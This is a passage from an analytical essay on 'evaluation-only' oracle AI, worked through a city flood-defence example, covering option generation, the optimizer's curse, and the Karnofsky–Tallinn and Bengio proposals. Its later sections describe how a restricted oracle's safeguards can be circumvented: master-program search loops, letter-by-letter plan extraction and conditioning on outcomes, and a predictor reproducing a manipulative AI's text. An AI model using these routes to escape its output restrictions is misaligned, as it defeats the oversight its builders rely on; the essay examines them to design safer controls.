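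| Options on the menu | Expected best, normal values (standard deviations above average) | Expected best, Pareto values (the smallest possible value is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.86 | about 1,772 |

Suppose there are 20 sensible flood defences and the staff think of 10, which is slightly better than Siebert and Keeney's subjects managed. If the defences' values are normally distributed, the best of the 10 is on average 0.33 standard deviations worse than the best of all 20. With a standard deviation of 50 million dollars in net benefits, the city loses about 16 million. The best of a million defences would be worth a further 150 million more than the best of the 20. With Pareto values, missing half of the options lowers the expected best value by 29 per cent, because halving *n* divides √(πn) by √2. The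 expected best of a million is then more than 200 times the expected best of 20.

The table also suggests that Nutt's managers had the most to gain from thinking of another option. If the values of options are normally distributed, going from one option to two raises the expected value of the best one by 0.56 standard deviations, which is more than going from 10 to 20 does.

Nobody knows which distribution fits flood defences. The values of projects that do a fixed job in one place are probably closer to a normal distribution, since no wall can prevent more damage than the floods would have done. Drugs and algorithms are probably closer to a Pareto distribution, since people can copy a very good one everywhere.

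Assuming that options are independent overstates the value of long menus. A million sea walls that differ by a few centimetres are nearly the same option. If every pair of options has a correlation of 0.75, each figure in the normal column is halved. People's extra ideas also tend to resemble their earlier ones, as the students' did after a week's break. The assumption that missed options are as good as the others is consistent with Siebert and Keeney's result, but if "take the first" holds for the city's engineers, that assumption overstates what they lose.

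### When the forecasts are wrong

The last assumption, that the council learns every value exactly, is the least realistic. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described what goes wrong without it, and called the problem the optimizer's curse. If someone estimates the values of several options, with errors that are too high as often as too low, and picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average. This is because an option is more likely to come top if its value was overestimated. With three options of equal value, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

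When the options do differ, the size of the effect is easy to calculate for normal distributions. Let true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors a standard deviation of *s*, and let *m* be the expected best from the table. The winning option then has an average forecast of m√(1 + s²) and an average true value of m/√(1 + s²). If errors are as large as the real differences between options (*s* = 1), the results are as follows.

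| Options on the menu | Winner's forecast | Winner's true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

As the list of options grows, so does the council's disappointment, but the true value of the option it chooses grows too. The curse alone is a reason to distrust the winning forecast, but not to shorten the list.

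A short menu protects the council if the extra options are much harder to forecast. If ten familiar options have exact forecasts, the best is worth 1.54 on average. Suppose we add a million strange plans that are on average one standard deviation worse than the familiar ones, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 3. The top forecast among the strange plans will be about 14.4, but the plan will really be worth about 0.54. A council that takes the highest forecast will choose that plan and lose one standard deviation of value.

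Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and moving less reliable estimates further. The correct adjustment turns the 14.4 into 0.54, and the council takes the familiar option. But making it requires knowing how large the errors are, which is hardest for plans unlike anything anyone has tried. Occasional huge errors make the problem worse. If errors follow something like the Pareto distribution while true values follow the bell curve, the top forecast on a very long menu is almost certainly a mistake, and the option chosen is on average hardly better than one picked at random.

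If an oracle is well calibrated, so that events it gives a 12 per cent chance happen 12 per cent of the time, its most attractive forecasts are as trustworthy as the others and need no further correction. But an oracle that is well calibrated on the options people usually write may be poorly calibrated on the one plan in a million that a search picks out. People's limited imagination helps somewhat here, because the options they write mostly resemble past projects, for which the oracle has data.

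### Where machines have found what people missed

Forecast errors matter least in fields where a program can test an option quickly and exactly, and these are also the fields where machines have most clearly found things people had missed. The best-known case is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some professional commentators. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance that a person would make the move at about one in ten thousand, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. A Go board has only 361 points, so any player could have written that move down, but very few would have thought it worth considering. With so few options, people can list every legal move.

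AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds further versions from the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. A computer could have checked the new method at any time in those 56 years if someone had written it down. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that Google says recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources worldwide.

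On a collection of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it in about a fifth of cases. Where it only matched the known result, restricting the options to human ideas would have lost nothing. Some missed solutions are also already in print. When AI systems began working through the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems in 2025, several of their early successes turned out to be published proofs that nobody had connected with the problems. Gettys's students likewise had much of what they needed in memory.

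A flood plan is much harder to test than a program. Suppose the errors in forecasting how well plans will work have a standard deviation three times that of the plans' true values. The plan with the best forecast out of a million would then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations of true value better than the average plan, which is no better than the best of only ten plans with perfect forecasts. So relying on people's ideas probably loses the most in fields where a machine's ideas are easiest to check. Research proposals are difficult because the only sure way to check one is to do the research. A city might reasonably let a machine invent a better sorting algorithm for its records office while requiring that people write the flood plans.

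### Losing to rivals that accept no restriction

Even a modest loss could matter if competitors don't suffer it. Gwern argues that AIs that only give information will lose to AIs that act, partly because the first kind must wait for people. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of the total time that part takes. If a person accounts for half the time a share-trading program takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. People can also introduce errors. In chess contests between teams that each paired humans with computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, more and more games were decided by human errors, even slips of the mouse.

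Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about each question and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after testing far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof covers only the best possible agent, which training may not produce. An agent that is better at getting results may also get results its owner didn't want.

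This argument applies more strongly to evaluation-only oracles than to most tools. A route planner finds the routes itself, while a city with an evaluation-only oracle has to wait for its staff to think of options. For the flood defences, though, Amdahl's law limits how much time the city could save by automating that step. If the staff take 3 months to write the menu and the whole project takes 8 years, a machine that wrote options instantly would save about 3 per cent of the time. The pressure to automate is much greater in trading, warfare and software. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

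Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, replied that competition is a reason to stop at oracles. He argued that whatever kind of safe AI people build, somebody will be able to get more done with a less safe one, so people will have to agree at some point not to build the more dangerous kind. He thought they might as well stop at oracles, because stopping later would be harder. Turning an oracle into an agent takes some technical work, whereas a rogue employee might only have to delete the code that makes a cautious agent ask for permission. Inspectors might also be able to verify compliance with a rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen, while a rule about how cautious an agent must be would be blurry.

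Byrnes offered all this with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He also assumed that someone had already solved the technical problem of building an honest and capable oracle. A commenter objected that a company or government that had profited from each upgrade would insist that the next one was harmless too. Byrnes conceded that if neither kind of agreement is possible, it makes no difference which would be easier. His claim that it doesn't take much to make agents dangerous is plausible, but Tallinn's master program suggests that it may not take much to make oracles dangerous either.

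Not all of the reply applies to an oracle that may only evaluate options. Byrnes suggested that people could ask an oracle that proved too weak how to build a stronger one, but an evaluation-only oracle could only forecast how well people's own designs would work. His rule about pixels would have to be stricter, since a screen can display a plan. An inspector could check that the screen shows only forty probabilities, but it would be much harder to check that people had written the options. An option that a clerk types in looks the same whether he thought of it or copied it from another machine.

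## Can an oracle forecast an option without inventing parts of it?

Even if people have written every option, the oracle may have to invent parts of them to forecast their results. Karnofsky hoped that considering actions and scoring them were separable, so that builders could include one without the other. But if an oracle has to work out plans of its own to forecast well, the builders will have created the ability they meant to leave out, and will only have kept those plans out of its output.

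### Why checking is easier than finding

Separating evaluation from invention looks most plausible for puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to Yudkowsky's Rubik's cube by making the moves and looking at the cube. A computer trying to find one by brute force would have to search through about 10²⁵ possible sequences, because a standard cube allows 18 different turns at each of the 20 steps.

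Clever programs skip most of those sequences, but probably no program can skip enough of them on much larger cubes. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a scrambled cube with *n* squares along each edge has a solution of at most *k* moves. A question is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. A question in NP is NP-complete if a quick way of answering it would also give a quick way of answering every other question in NP. Nobody has found a quick way of answering any NP-complete question, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

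This gap especially favours the strict version of the design. Forecasting what one option leads to is like trying out one proposed solution, whereas declaring an option the best available requires ruling out all the others, which is hard even for the cube.

A trained model can also learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them reliably. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers a language model that scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it to write that answer. The paper proves that such a model can learn to recognise correct answers while its chance of writing one rises by at most a constant factor. If that factor is ten, a model that starts out writing a correct answer once in a billion tries can become a reliable checker and still write one only once in a hundred million tries.

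Tests on working models are less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. Each generally judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. That is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would match the share written correctly, and one that rejected every step would beat it on problems where most steps were wrong. The advantage of checking over producing may also be smaller for facts than for puzzles. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one experiment that found no such advantage on factual questions, which the paper attributes to the model already knowing the facts well. In another experiment it cites, models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

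Unlike a sequence of cube moves, the options a city considers are incomplete, and people react to them.

### Filling in a vague option

Suppose a councillor ignores the staff's wording and asks the oracle about "build a sea wall". That phrase covers walls with opposite effects. *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests* (Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues, 2016) studied Japanese towns hit by tsunamis in 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. Walls higher than 5 metres generally reduced deaths and damage to homes, while lower ones appear to have encouraged people to build in dangerous places and made the damage worse. Nearly all the evidence about walls comes from 2011, because only six of the places in the data had one when the earlier tsunamis struck. Towns with high walls may also differ from the others in ways that the analysis missed. The wall on the city's menu, at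 4.5 metres, would be in the lower group, though the study covered tsunamis rather than storm floods.

Now suppose that a high wall would leave an 8 per cent chance of a flood entering 500 or more homes by the end of 2050, and that a low wall with new houses crowded behind it would leave a 40 per cent chance. The forecasts for buyouts and wetlands are still 18 and 30 per cent. If *p* is the oracle's probability that "build a sea wall" will turn out to mean the high one, its flood forecast is

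p × 8% + (1 − p) × 40%.

| How the oracle fills in "build a sea wall" | Flood forecast | Option with the lowest flood forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the high wall | 8% | sea wall |
| Averages, with *p* = 75% | 16% | sea wall |
| Averages, with *p* = 50% | 24% | buyouts |
| Assumes the low wall | 40% | buyouts, with the sea wall last |

The sea wall loses its lead once *p* falls below about 69 per cent, although neither wall has changed. Councillors who see only the 16 or the 24 can't tell how much of that number depends on the water and how much depends on which wall the oracle expects.

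The average is the right answer if somebody else will decide the height later, such as a finance ministry that has yet to announce its grant. It is an odd answer if the councillors will decide it themselves, because the oracle is then predicting their own decision and reporting it back to them as a risk. They would learn more from two separate forecasts.

An oracle could also fill the gap with the best wall it can devise. It might find an ingenious design that cuts the risk to 3 per cent and report only that figure. The council would learn that a very good wall exists but not what it looks like. To benefit, the council would have to ask for the design, and it would be back to reviewing a machine-written plan.

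An oracle can average over the walls people would probably build without bringing back that danger. A search would tend to pick out a rare design that looks excellent but would be disastrous, while an average gives that design very little weight. An oracle is therefore much safer if it fills gaps with the details it expects rather than the ones it rates best, even though either way it has to supply details nobody wrote down.

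### Working out what other people will think of

Even when an option is fully described, an oracle has to invent something to forecast it, because the forecast also depends on what other people do. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a chess puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. A program that only counted pieces would score the knight move as the loss of a knight. To score it correctly, a program has to find the rook move, which wasn't part of the option it was asked to evaluate.

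In general, a move is worth whatever it leads to when both sides then play as well as they can:

value(my move) = min over replies ( max over my answers ( min over further replies ( … ))).

If every chess position allows 30 moves, a program that scores a proposed move by looking three moves past it has to consider 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. Choosing the best of White's 30 possible first moves takes only 30 times as much of the same work. To score a single move well, the program already has to choose good moves for both sides at every later step. Someone who asks it to score each possible first move can get it to choose the first move too.

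A neural network might avoid the search by recognising good positions at a glance, as strong players often do. Jenner and colleagues tested this on the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They ran the network without the engine's search program, so it chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. They then collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could identify the player's best follow-up to the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers also replaced the activity at the follow-up's destination square with activity from a slightly altered position. The average drop in the odds of the correct first move was equivalent to its probability falling from 50 to 13 per cent.

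In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that other habits the network has learned can override its look-ahead. The network may therefore have found a good plan even when it gives a poor answer.

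These results show that a network can learn to plan ahead without anybody programming it to, in a task where planning helps. They don't prove that a pure forecaster would do the same, because this network's job is to choose moves, and Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead.

Planning would help an oracle forecast the buyouts. The city has offered to buy 900 homes at market value, so owners could first sell houses to one another at inflated prices to raise the market value. An oracle might put the chance of overspending at 25 per cent if it misses this scheme and at 40 per cent if it finds it. The second forecast is better because the oracle has worked out how owners could defraud the city, even if it outputs only the probability.

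Forecasters can sometimes do without such ideas. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. With records of a thousand earlier buyouts, an oracle could learn how often people cheat without working out how they do it. Since the options people write mostly resemble past projects, this approach may cover much of what a city asks. It works less well for a new kind of option or against an opponent who is looking for something new. In those cases, the forecast depends on how well the oracle guesses what people will come up with.

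### A component for proposing statements

In LawZero's 2026 design, by Bengio and colleagues, a separate component does this kind of invention. The Predictor can give a probability directly, or it can use the Explainer, a trained model that proposes intermediate statements bearing on the question. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns probabilities to these statements, and the final answer is an average over the possibilities.

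Suppose the question is whether a flood will enter 500 or more homes if the city builds the wall. The Explainer might propose "Builders put up 300 new homes behind the wall by 2040". If the Predictor gives this a 40 per cent chance, and puts the chance of the flood at 21 per cent if it is true and 6 per cent if it is false, the answer is

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 6% = 12%.

The full design uses sets of such statements, sometimes linked in a chain, and estimates the average from random samples because there are too many combinations to evaluate them all.

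The Explainer's output is invention by any ordinary standard. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a proof sketch, which can make a mathematical conjecture much easier to judge than a direct guess would. For the buyouts, a good Explainer would propose the house-trading fraud.

According to the paper, none of this is choosing actions, because consequence-invariant training never rewards effects on the world. Even if a learned component selects which outside tools to use, its success must be measured by how well it improves the fit to the training target. The system considers the fraud because doing so helps with a forecast, and no part of the system is rewarded if somebody commits it. When the system needs to act or explore, the design leaves that to program code that people can inspect.

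That seems right, since thinking of a fraud to estimate its likelihood is different from thinking of one to commit it. But the Explainer still chooses what the Predictor considers, and the choice can change the forecast. The rules of probability require a perfectly consistent Predictor to give 12 per cent whichever statements the Explainer proposes. An imperfect one might give 8 per cent at first and 12 per cent after considering the new homes. Training penalises such inconsistencies, but the paper's case for accuracy assumes plenty of data and computing power. The paper also concedes that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express as statements, which an Explainer would not reveal.

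The Explainer creates another difficulty for an evaluation-only oracle. The system can print the intermediate statements beside the forecast to show people the reasons for it. If one of them is "Most owners have raised their houses on stilts", the council has read a machine's description of the option that nobody at city hall thought of. The councillors may be glad to have it, but a strict design would have to keep the statements from everyone involved in the decision, perhaps showing them only to outside auditors. The councillors would then lose their best explanation of the 12 per cent.

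### What it costs to leave less open

The staff can fix a vague option by describing it more fully. A description that leaves 20 yes-or-no choices open fits more than a million possible walls, but the staff need to make only 20 decisions to specify one. However, engineers would have to settle the details of three projects before the council rejects two of them, and the forecast would apply only if the city then built what they had specified.

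No description can settle everything the city will do until 2050. If each of the 18 years from 2033 to 2050 can be quiet, ordinary or stormy, there are about 387 million possible sequences, and a complete plan would state the city's response to every one. People usually write a rule instead, such as raising the wall by half a metre whenever a flood comes close to the top, or leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. A rule is still something people have written, but if they leave the decision open, the oracle has to predict what future engineers will think of.

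The staff could also ask about several versions of each option. Three wall heights, each with and without a ban on new building behind the wall, make six versions. With three outcomes each, the councillors would have to read 18 numbers about the wall instead of three. The staff also need to know which details matter, and someone who has never heard of low walls attracting new houses may not think of the ban. The oracle could name the detail that its forecast depends on most, but that is a hint, and in Gettys's experiments people who got a general hint thought of several more actions.

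Another remedy is for the oracle to refuse vague options. It might return an option to the staff whenever the flood forecasts for two likely versions differ by more than ten percentage points. "Build a sea wall" would go back if one version had a forecast of 8 per cent and another 40 per cent. But the oracle has to work out the versions before it can compare them, so it still invents parts of the option, even when it gives no forecast. A refusal without an explanation also doesn't tell the staff what to fix, so they might need several attempts. If the limit were strict enough, no option would pass.

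Bengio and colleagues instead require the Predictor not to rule out the intended reading of a statement with confidence unless the data justify it, so ambiguity stays in the forecast as uncertainty. A guardrail then withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of some designated harm by more than the designers allow. Suppose the chance of that harm is 1 per cent if the system withholds its answer. Releasing the answer leaves it at 1 per cent on a harmless reading of the question and raises it to 11 per cent on a dangerous one. If the dangerous reading has a 10 per cent chance of being the right one, releasing the answer doubles the overall chance of harm to 2 per cent. The guardrail adds no work for the staff, but it is meant to prevent disasters. If an option could mean either a high wall or a low one, the guardrail might well let through a forecast that falls between the two.

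### Outputs, computations and goals

Builders can limit the oracle's output to forecasts for the options on the menu and withhold any intermediate statements that amount to new options. Doing both preserves the protection against machine-written plans, because nobody can carry out a plan the oracle never outputs.

Forecasting an option and inventing parts of it can be separate computations for the Rubik's cube, but mostly not for cities. An oracle that forecasts how speculators, rival companies or hostile armies will respond has to be able to work out much of what they would work out themselves. Builders could avoid giving it this ability if they accepted worse forecasts or restricted it to familiar kinds of option for which it has good records. Otherwise they will have built something that can plan, and removing the restriction on its output may take very little work, as with Tallinn's master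 program.

The remaining kind of separation is between goals. An oracle can devise a fraud or a chess move only to make its forecast accurate, without having any goal that depends on which option wins. Bengio and colleagues claim this separation for their design, and it matters most once an oracle can plan. It is also the hardest kind to confirm from outside, because an oracle whose goals did depend on the council's choice could produce the same kind of table.

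## Does repeated questioning turn evaluation into generation?

Few people would consult a forecaster only once about an important decision. If the council dislikes something in the table, it has the staff change an option and asks again. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, this repeated questioning is part of the design. A Google Maps user who doesn't like the suggested route can ask for a different road and get new directions. With an evaluation-only oracle, the user has to come up with the alternative route themselves.

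When people question an oracle repeatedly, they still write every option, but each forecast influences what they write next. After enough rounds, the final option may be one that nobody would have written at the start.

### Moving the sea wall

Suppose the councillor who gives a major flood 6 penalty points, overspending 2 and the departure of a thousand residents 1 tries to improve the staff's design for the sea wall. In each round she changes the wall's height or position, asks for new forecasts and keeps whichever design has the lower penalty. The figures are again invented.

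| Round | Design she asks about | Major flood | Overspending | 1,000 people leave | Penalty | Does she keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.5 m, harbour front | 12% | 70% | 10% | 2.22 | |
| 1 | 5.5 m, harbour front | 8% | 85% | 10% | 2.28 | no |
| 2 | 4.5 m, 100 m inland | 13% | 50% | 12% | 1.90 | yes |
| 3 | 4.5 m, 200 m inland | 15% | 35% | 22% | 1.82 | yes |
| 4 | 5.5 m, 200 m inland | 9% | 45% | 22% | 1.66 | yes |
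| 5 | 5.5 m, 300 m inland | 10% | 30% | 35% | 1.55 | yes |

She rejects the extra metre in the first round and accepts it in the fourth, because building higher costs less on firm ground than in the harbour. After five rounds the wall runs 300 metres inland. Suppose 400 homes now stand between it and the sea. They will flood in every bad storm, but the first column covers only floods that enter 500 or more homes. The council would probably have refused to consider giving up the city's waterfront if somebody had proposed it at the start. She reached that plan through changes that each looked sensible, and unintentionally found a gap in the list of outcomes.

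A choice between two variants gives one bit, so 20 rounds can pick out any one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 designs. For example, ten rounds that each halve the range of heights can select one of 1,024 heights, and ten more can do the same for positions. The councillor proposes the variants and sets the penalty points, but the forecasts determine which variants she keeps. If the flood forecast in the third round had been 17 per cent instead of 15, the penalty would have been 1.94 and she would have left the wall 100 metres inland.

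She can reach any of a million designs, but she sees at most 40 of them in 20 rounds, so she may not find the best one. If their values were independent random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 40 would be 2.16 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million. She can do better only because similar walls have similar results, so she can learn from each forecast about walls she hasn't asked about. This method is poor at finding new kinds of option, because no series of small changes to a wall's height and position will turn it into houses on stilts.

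### Handing the search to a program

Tallinn's "master" program does what the councillor does, without the councillor. A simple version for an evaluation-only oracle might look like this:

```
$best = $first_option;
repeat 1000000 times {
  $variant = random_change($best);
  if (penalty($variant) < penalty($best)) { $best = $variant; }
}
print $best;
```

Here `penalty` queries the oracle for forecasts and adds up the points. The program itself contributes a random change, such as making the wall ten centimetres higher. All the knowledge about walls and water is in the oracle, but the program and the oracle together form a general optimiser. Someone could replace the penalty formula and use the same few lines to look for a way to win an election.

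Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about how likely anyone was to do this. Tallinn called a powerful oracle inherently unstable, because a master program could also ask it for improvements to its own code and then install them. Karnofsky had mostly conceded that the loop would be easy to add. He still thought a program that only sends packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person, but he considered the arguments that it would overpower people anyway probably correct.

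His stronger reply was about what people would choose to do. He wrote that connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and that people let software act only once they are very confident it is safe. He thought even an unethical owner would have the loop stop and display its best action instead of carrying it out. The commercial push towards AI agents since then is evidence against this prediction.

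Tallinn's example also has a technical problem, because his program asks the oracle for the best packets to send, and an evaluation-only oracle doesn't answer that question. The program would have to supply the packets itself, and a random change to a packet almost never affects the atmosphere. If every forecast is 0 per cent, the program has no basis for choosing which variant to keep. Random changes work better for sea walls, where most variants make at least a small difference. For harder goals, a programmer would need a better source of variants than chance.

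Some safety researchers have considered running such a search for good purposes. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine how people could safely use a powerful AI that only predicts. They suggest that it could search many possible arguments and actions for the ones most likely to persuade other developers to slow down. They think forecasts of the next few days might be safe enough for this, though still quite risky, and warn that the model might also help people argue convincingly for something false.

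They also describe how choosing actions by their predicted results can go wrong. If a model predicts only what cameras will show, and people always take the action predicted to show the most happy faces, they may end up with a world where people only look happy. Similarly, a program designed to reduce the number of floods in the city's records could arrive at an option that stops anyone from recording them.

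The oracle in such a loop doesn't need a goal of its own. It can give the same forecast for a given wall however the program uses that forecast. The line of code that keeps one design and discards the other steers the loop towards a particular result. That line is outside the oracle, where an inspector can look for it.

In their 2025 outline of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent. They propose sending every query to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones. This prevents the oracle from learning about its situation over many rounds, but it doesn't stop the search, because the councillor only has to keep a note of the best design so far. They also concede that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question. By the nineteenth round, the menu of options could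 reveal a lot about the earlier rounds.

### A person, a committee and a program

The same search is much safer when people run it slowly. Suppose the city has 40 weeks to improve one design, and each round requires three forecasts for the new variant. A person working 40 hours a week needs half an hour per round. A committee meets every two weeks and considers one change per meeting. A program needs one second per round and runs continuously.

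| Who runs the search | Rounds in 40 weeks | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 20 | 60 |
| Person | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| Program | about 24 million | about 73 million |

The committee is the slowest, but it will probably understand the result best. Its minutes record why it made each change, and having several members makes it more likely that someone will remember the 400 homes outside the wall and ask for another column in the table. But if the members weigh the outcomes differently, a majority may prefer the second design to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, so the result depends on when they stop.

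One person working alone can also notice the homes and change the table, though after 3,200 rounds she won't remember why she rejected most of the variants. If she is tired and accepts whichever variant has the lowest penalty, she is making the same choice the program would make, but more slowly.

The program never checks whether its formula is right. Nobody will read the 24 million entries in its log, so the council has to look for hidden faults in the final design as if the oracle had written it. If one plan in a million looks excellent but would be disastrous, as in the earlier example, 24 million variants would include about 24 such plans, while the person's 3,200 variants would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any.

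Tallinn expected competition to favour the program, because rival owners would want to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but didn't think it was very relevant.

### Asking for a plan in the form of a forecast

People can also get a plan with a single question. "Which plan will the council have adopted, given that flood damage fell by 80 per cent?" is a question about the future, and events could show whether the answer was right. But it turns the usual conditional forecast around. Instead of P(outcome | option), it asks for P(option | outcome), and Bayes' rule connects the two:

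P(option | outcome) = P(option) × P(outcome | option) / P(outcome).

In the next table, the council will probably build the wall, but there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will think of raising the houses on stilts and that the council will agree. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Chance that the council adopts it | Chance of an 80% fall in damage under this plan | Chance that this was the plan, given an 80% fall | Chance of a 95% fall under this plan | Chance that this was the plan, given a 95% fall |
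|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 60% | 5% | 64% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Wetlands | 25% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Buyouts | 14% | 6% | 18% | 1% | 15% |
| Stilts | 1% | 60% | 13% | 50% | 53% |

If damage fell by 80 per cent, the most likely plan is still the wall, because the council was already likely to build it and calm weather could explain the rest of the reduction. If damage fell by 95 per cent, calm weather is a less likely explanation, and the most likely plan is stilts. As the condition becomes more demanding, the answer depends less on what the council tends to do and more on what would work. The oracle has only made a forecast, but the forecast describes a plan that the council could carry out and that nobody at city hall had written.

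Such answers can also mislead. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a predictor given an observation infers the situations most likely to have produced it. For example, given that someone finds buried treasure tomorrow, it infers that the treasure was probably already there today. A large fall in recorded damage could result from a good plan, but also from mild winters or bad record-keeping.

Machine-learning researchers deliberately use the same method with decision transformers, models that predict the reward they will get before producing the output that earns it. Users can set that prediction to a high reward to get outputs that are likely to earn one. Hubinger and colleagues like that this lets people control how much reward they ask for, but warn that a careless user could ask a model for a reward far higher than any in its training data.

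A user can get a plan from an oracle by asking it to predict what somebody else would write, as in "What would a panel of engineers propose?" A commenter in the LessWrong thread *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* described a more elaborate version. The user puts the oracle in a virtual world, lets it observe a plot to steal some complex designs, and asks what it will see next just as the designs are about to appear, so an accurate forecast has to contain them.

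Hubinger and colleagues propose using a powerful predictor mainly to predict human work. People could tell it that a researcher has started a project and ask what the results look like a year later, and it would have to predict what the researcher did in between. Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given a title for a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human goals, the model wrote that no single solution existed. When they changed the title to present the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to offer a full solution, which is much easier than producing one.

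The predicted author may not be human. Hubinger and colleagues compare asking for an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990, when the players would have been people, with asking for one from 2022, when at least one player would almost certainly have been a computer. If the city asks for a flood plan better than engineers could plausibly write, the most likely author may be a powerful AI, perhaps one that wants to manipulate its readers. The oracle would then print its best guess at what that AI would write, which could be dangerous even if the oracle were much less capable than that AI.

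Repeated questioning can make the oracle more likely to predict text written by an AI. If the staff feed a predicted year of research back to the oracle and ask for the next year's, its input contains a year's work that appeared overnight, and an AI is a likelier source of that work than a team of people. Running separate questions side by side avoids this problem, but each one may still have some chance *p* of producing a manipulative AI's text. If those chances are independent, the staff can expect to get such a text after about 1/*p* questions. One of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to ask for nothing better than people would be likely to produce.

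A strict evaluation-only oracle prints only numbers, so it cannot answer either question with a plan. But a program could still extract one by entering "commission a panel of engineers" as the option and "the panel's report begins with A" as an outcome, then trying B, C and the rest. It would keep the most probable letter and repeat the process for each later character. With 26 letters and a space, a plan of 5,300 characters would take about 143,000 forecasts, or 40 hours at one per second. Language models already write in much the same way, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adding it to what they have.

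### Three possible rules

A cap on questions should limit the number of forecasts. Limiting rounds is not enough, because one round with a million options is also a search, and the letter-by-letter method needs only one option. A cap of 120 forecasts per decision would allow three rounds of eight options, with five outcomes for each option. It would stop master programs and keep the simple letter-by-letter method from getting past the fourth letter. The staff could still replace a menu if every option on it was bad.

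Capping the number of rounds prevents some useful refinement. If the councillor had stopped after three rounds, she would have made only 60 per cent of the improvement she made in five, though she would also have left fewer homes outside the wall. The oracle's operator can enforce the cap by counting rounds, without knowing who thought of each option. Deciding what counts as one decision is harder, because the staff could get around the cap by dividing the wall into ten small projects or using forecasts that another city had requested.

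The staff could submit every option before they see any forecast, and the operator could enforce this by releasing all the forecasts together. The forecasts then couldn't influence what the staff write, but the staff also couldn't fix any flaws the forecasts reveal. If the forecasts showed that a low wall would fail because people would build houses behind it, the staff couldn't add a ban on building there. This would be like forbidding legislators to redraft a bill after seeing its official cost estimate.

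The rule also needs a limit on the length of the menu. Otherwise the staff could submit 121 walls, combining 11 heights with 11 positions, and these might include the one 300 metres inland. Even with a limit, the rule doesn't stop the staff from using this year's forecasts to write next year's options. For most city projects, the rule seems to prevent too much learning to be worthwhile.

One safeguard is to ban questions whose answer is a plan. In a conditional forecast, written P(outcome | option), the city's options may appear only to the right of the bar. The operator can partly enforce this with a form that has separate boxes for the option, the outcome and the date, and that returns only a probability. A human checker would also have to reject outcomes that contain an option, such as "the panel recommends stilts". The city would lose a way to discover new kinds of option, which people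 are bad at thinking of and small revisions rarely produce.

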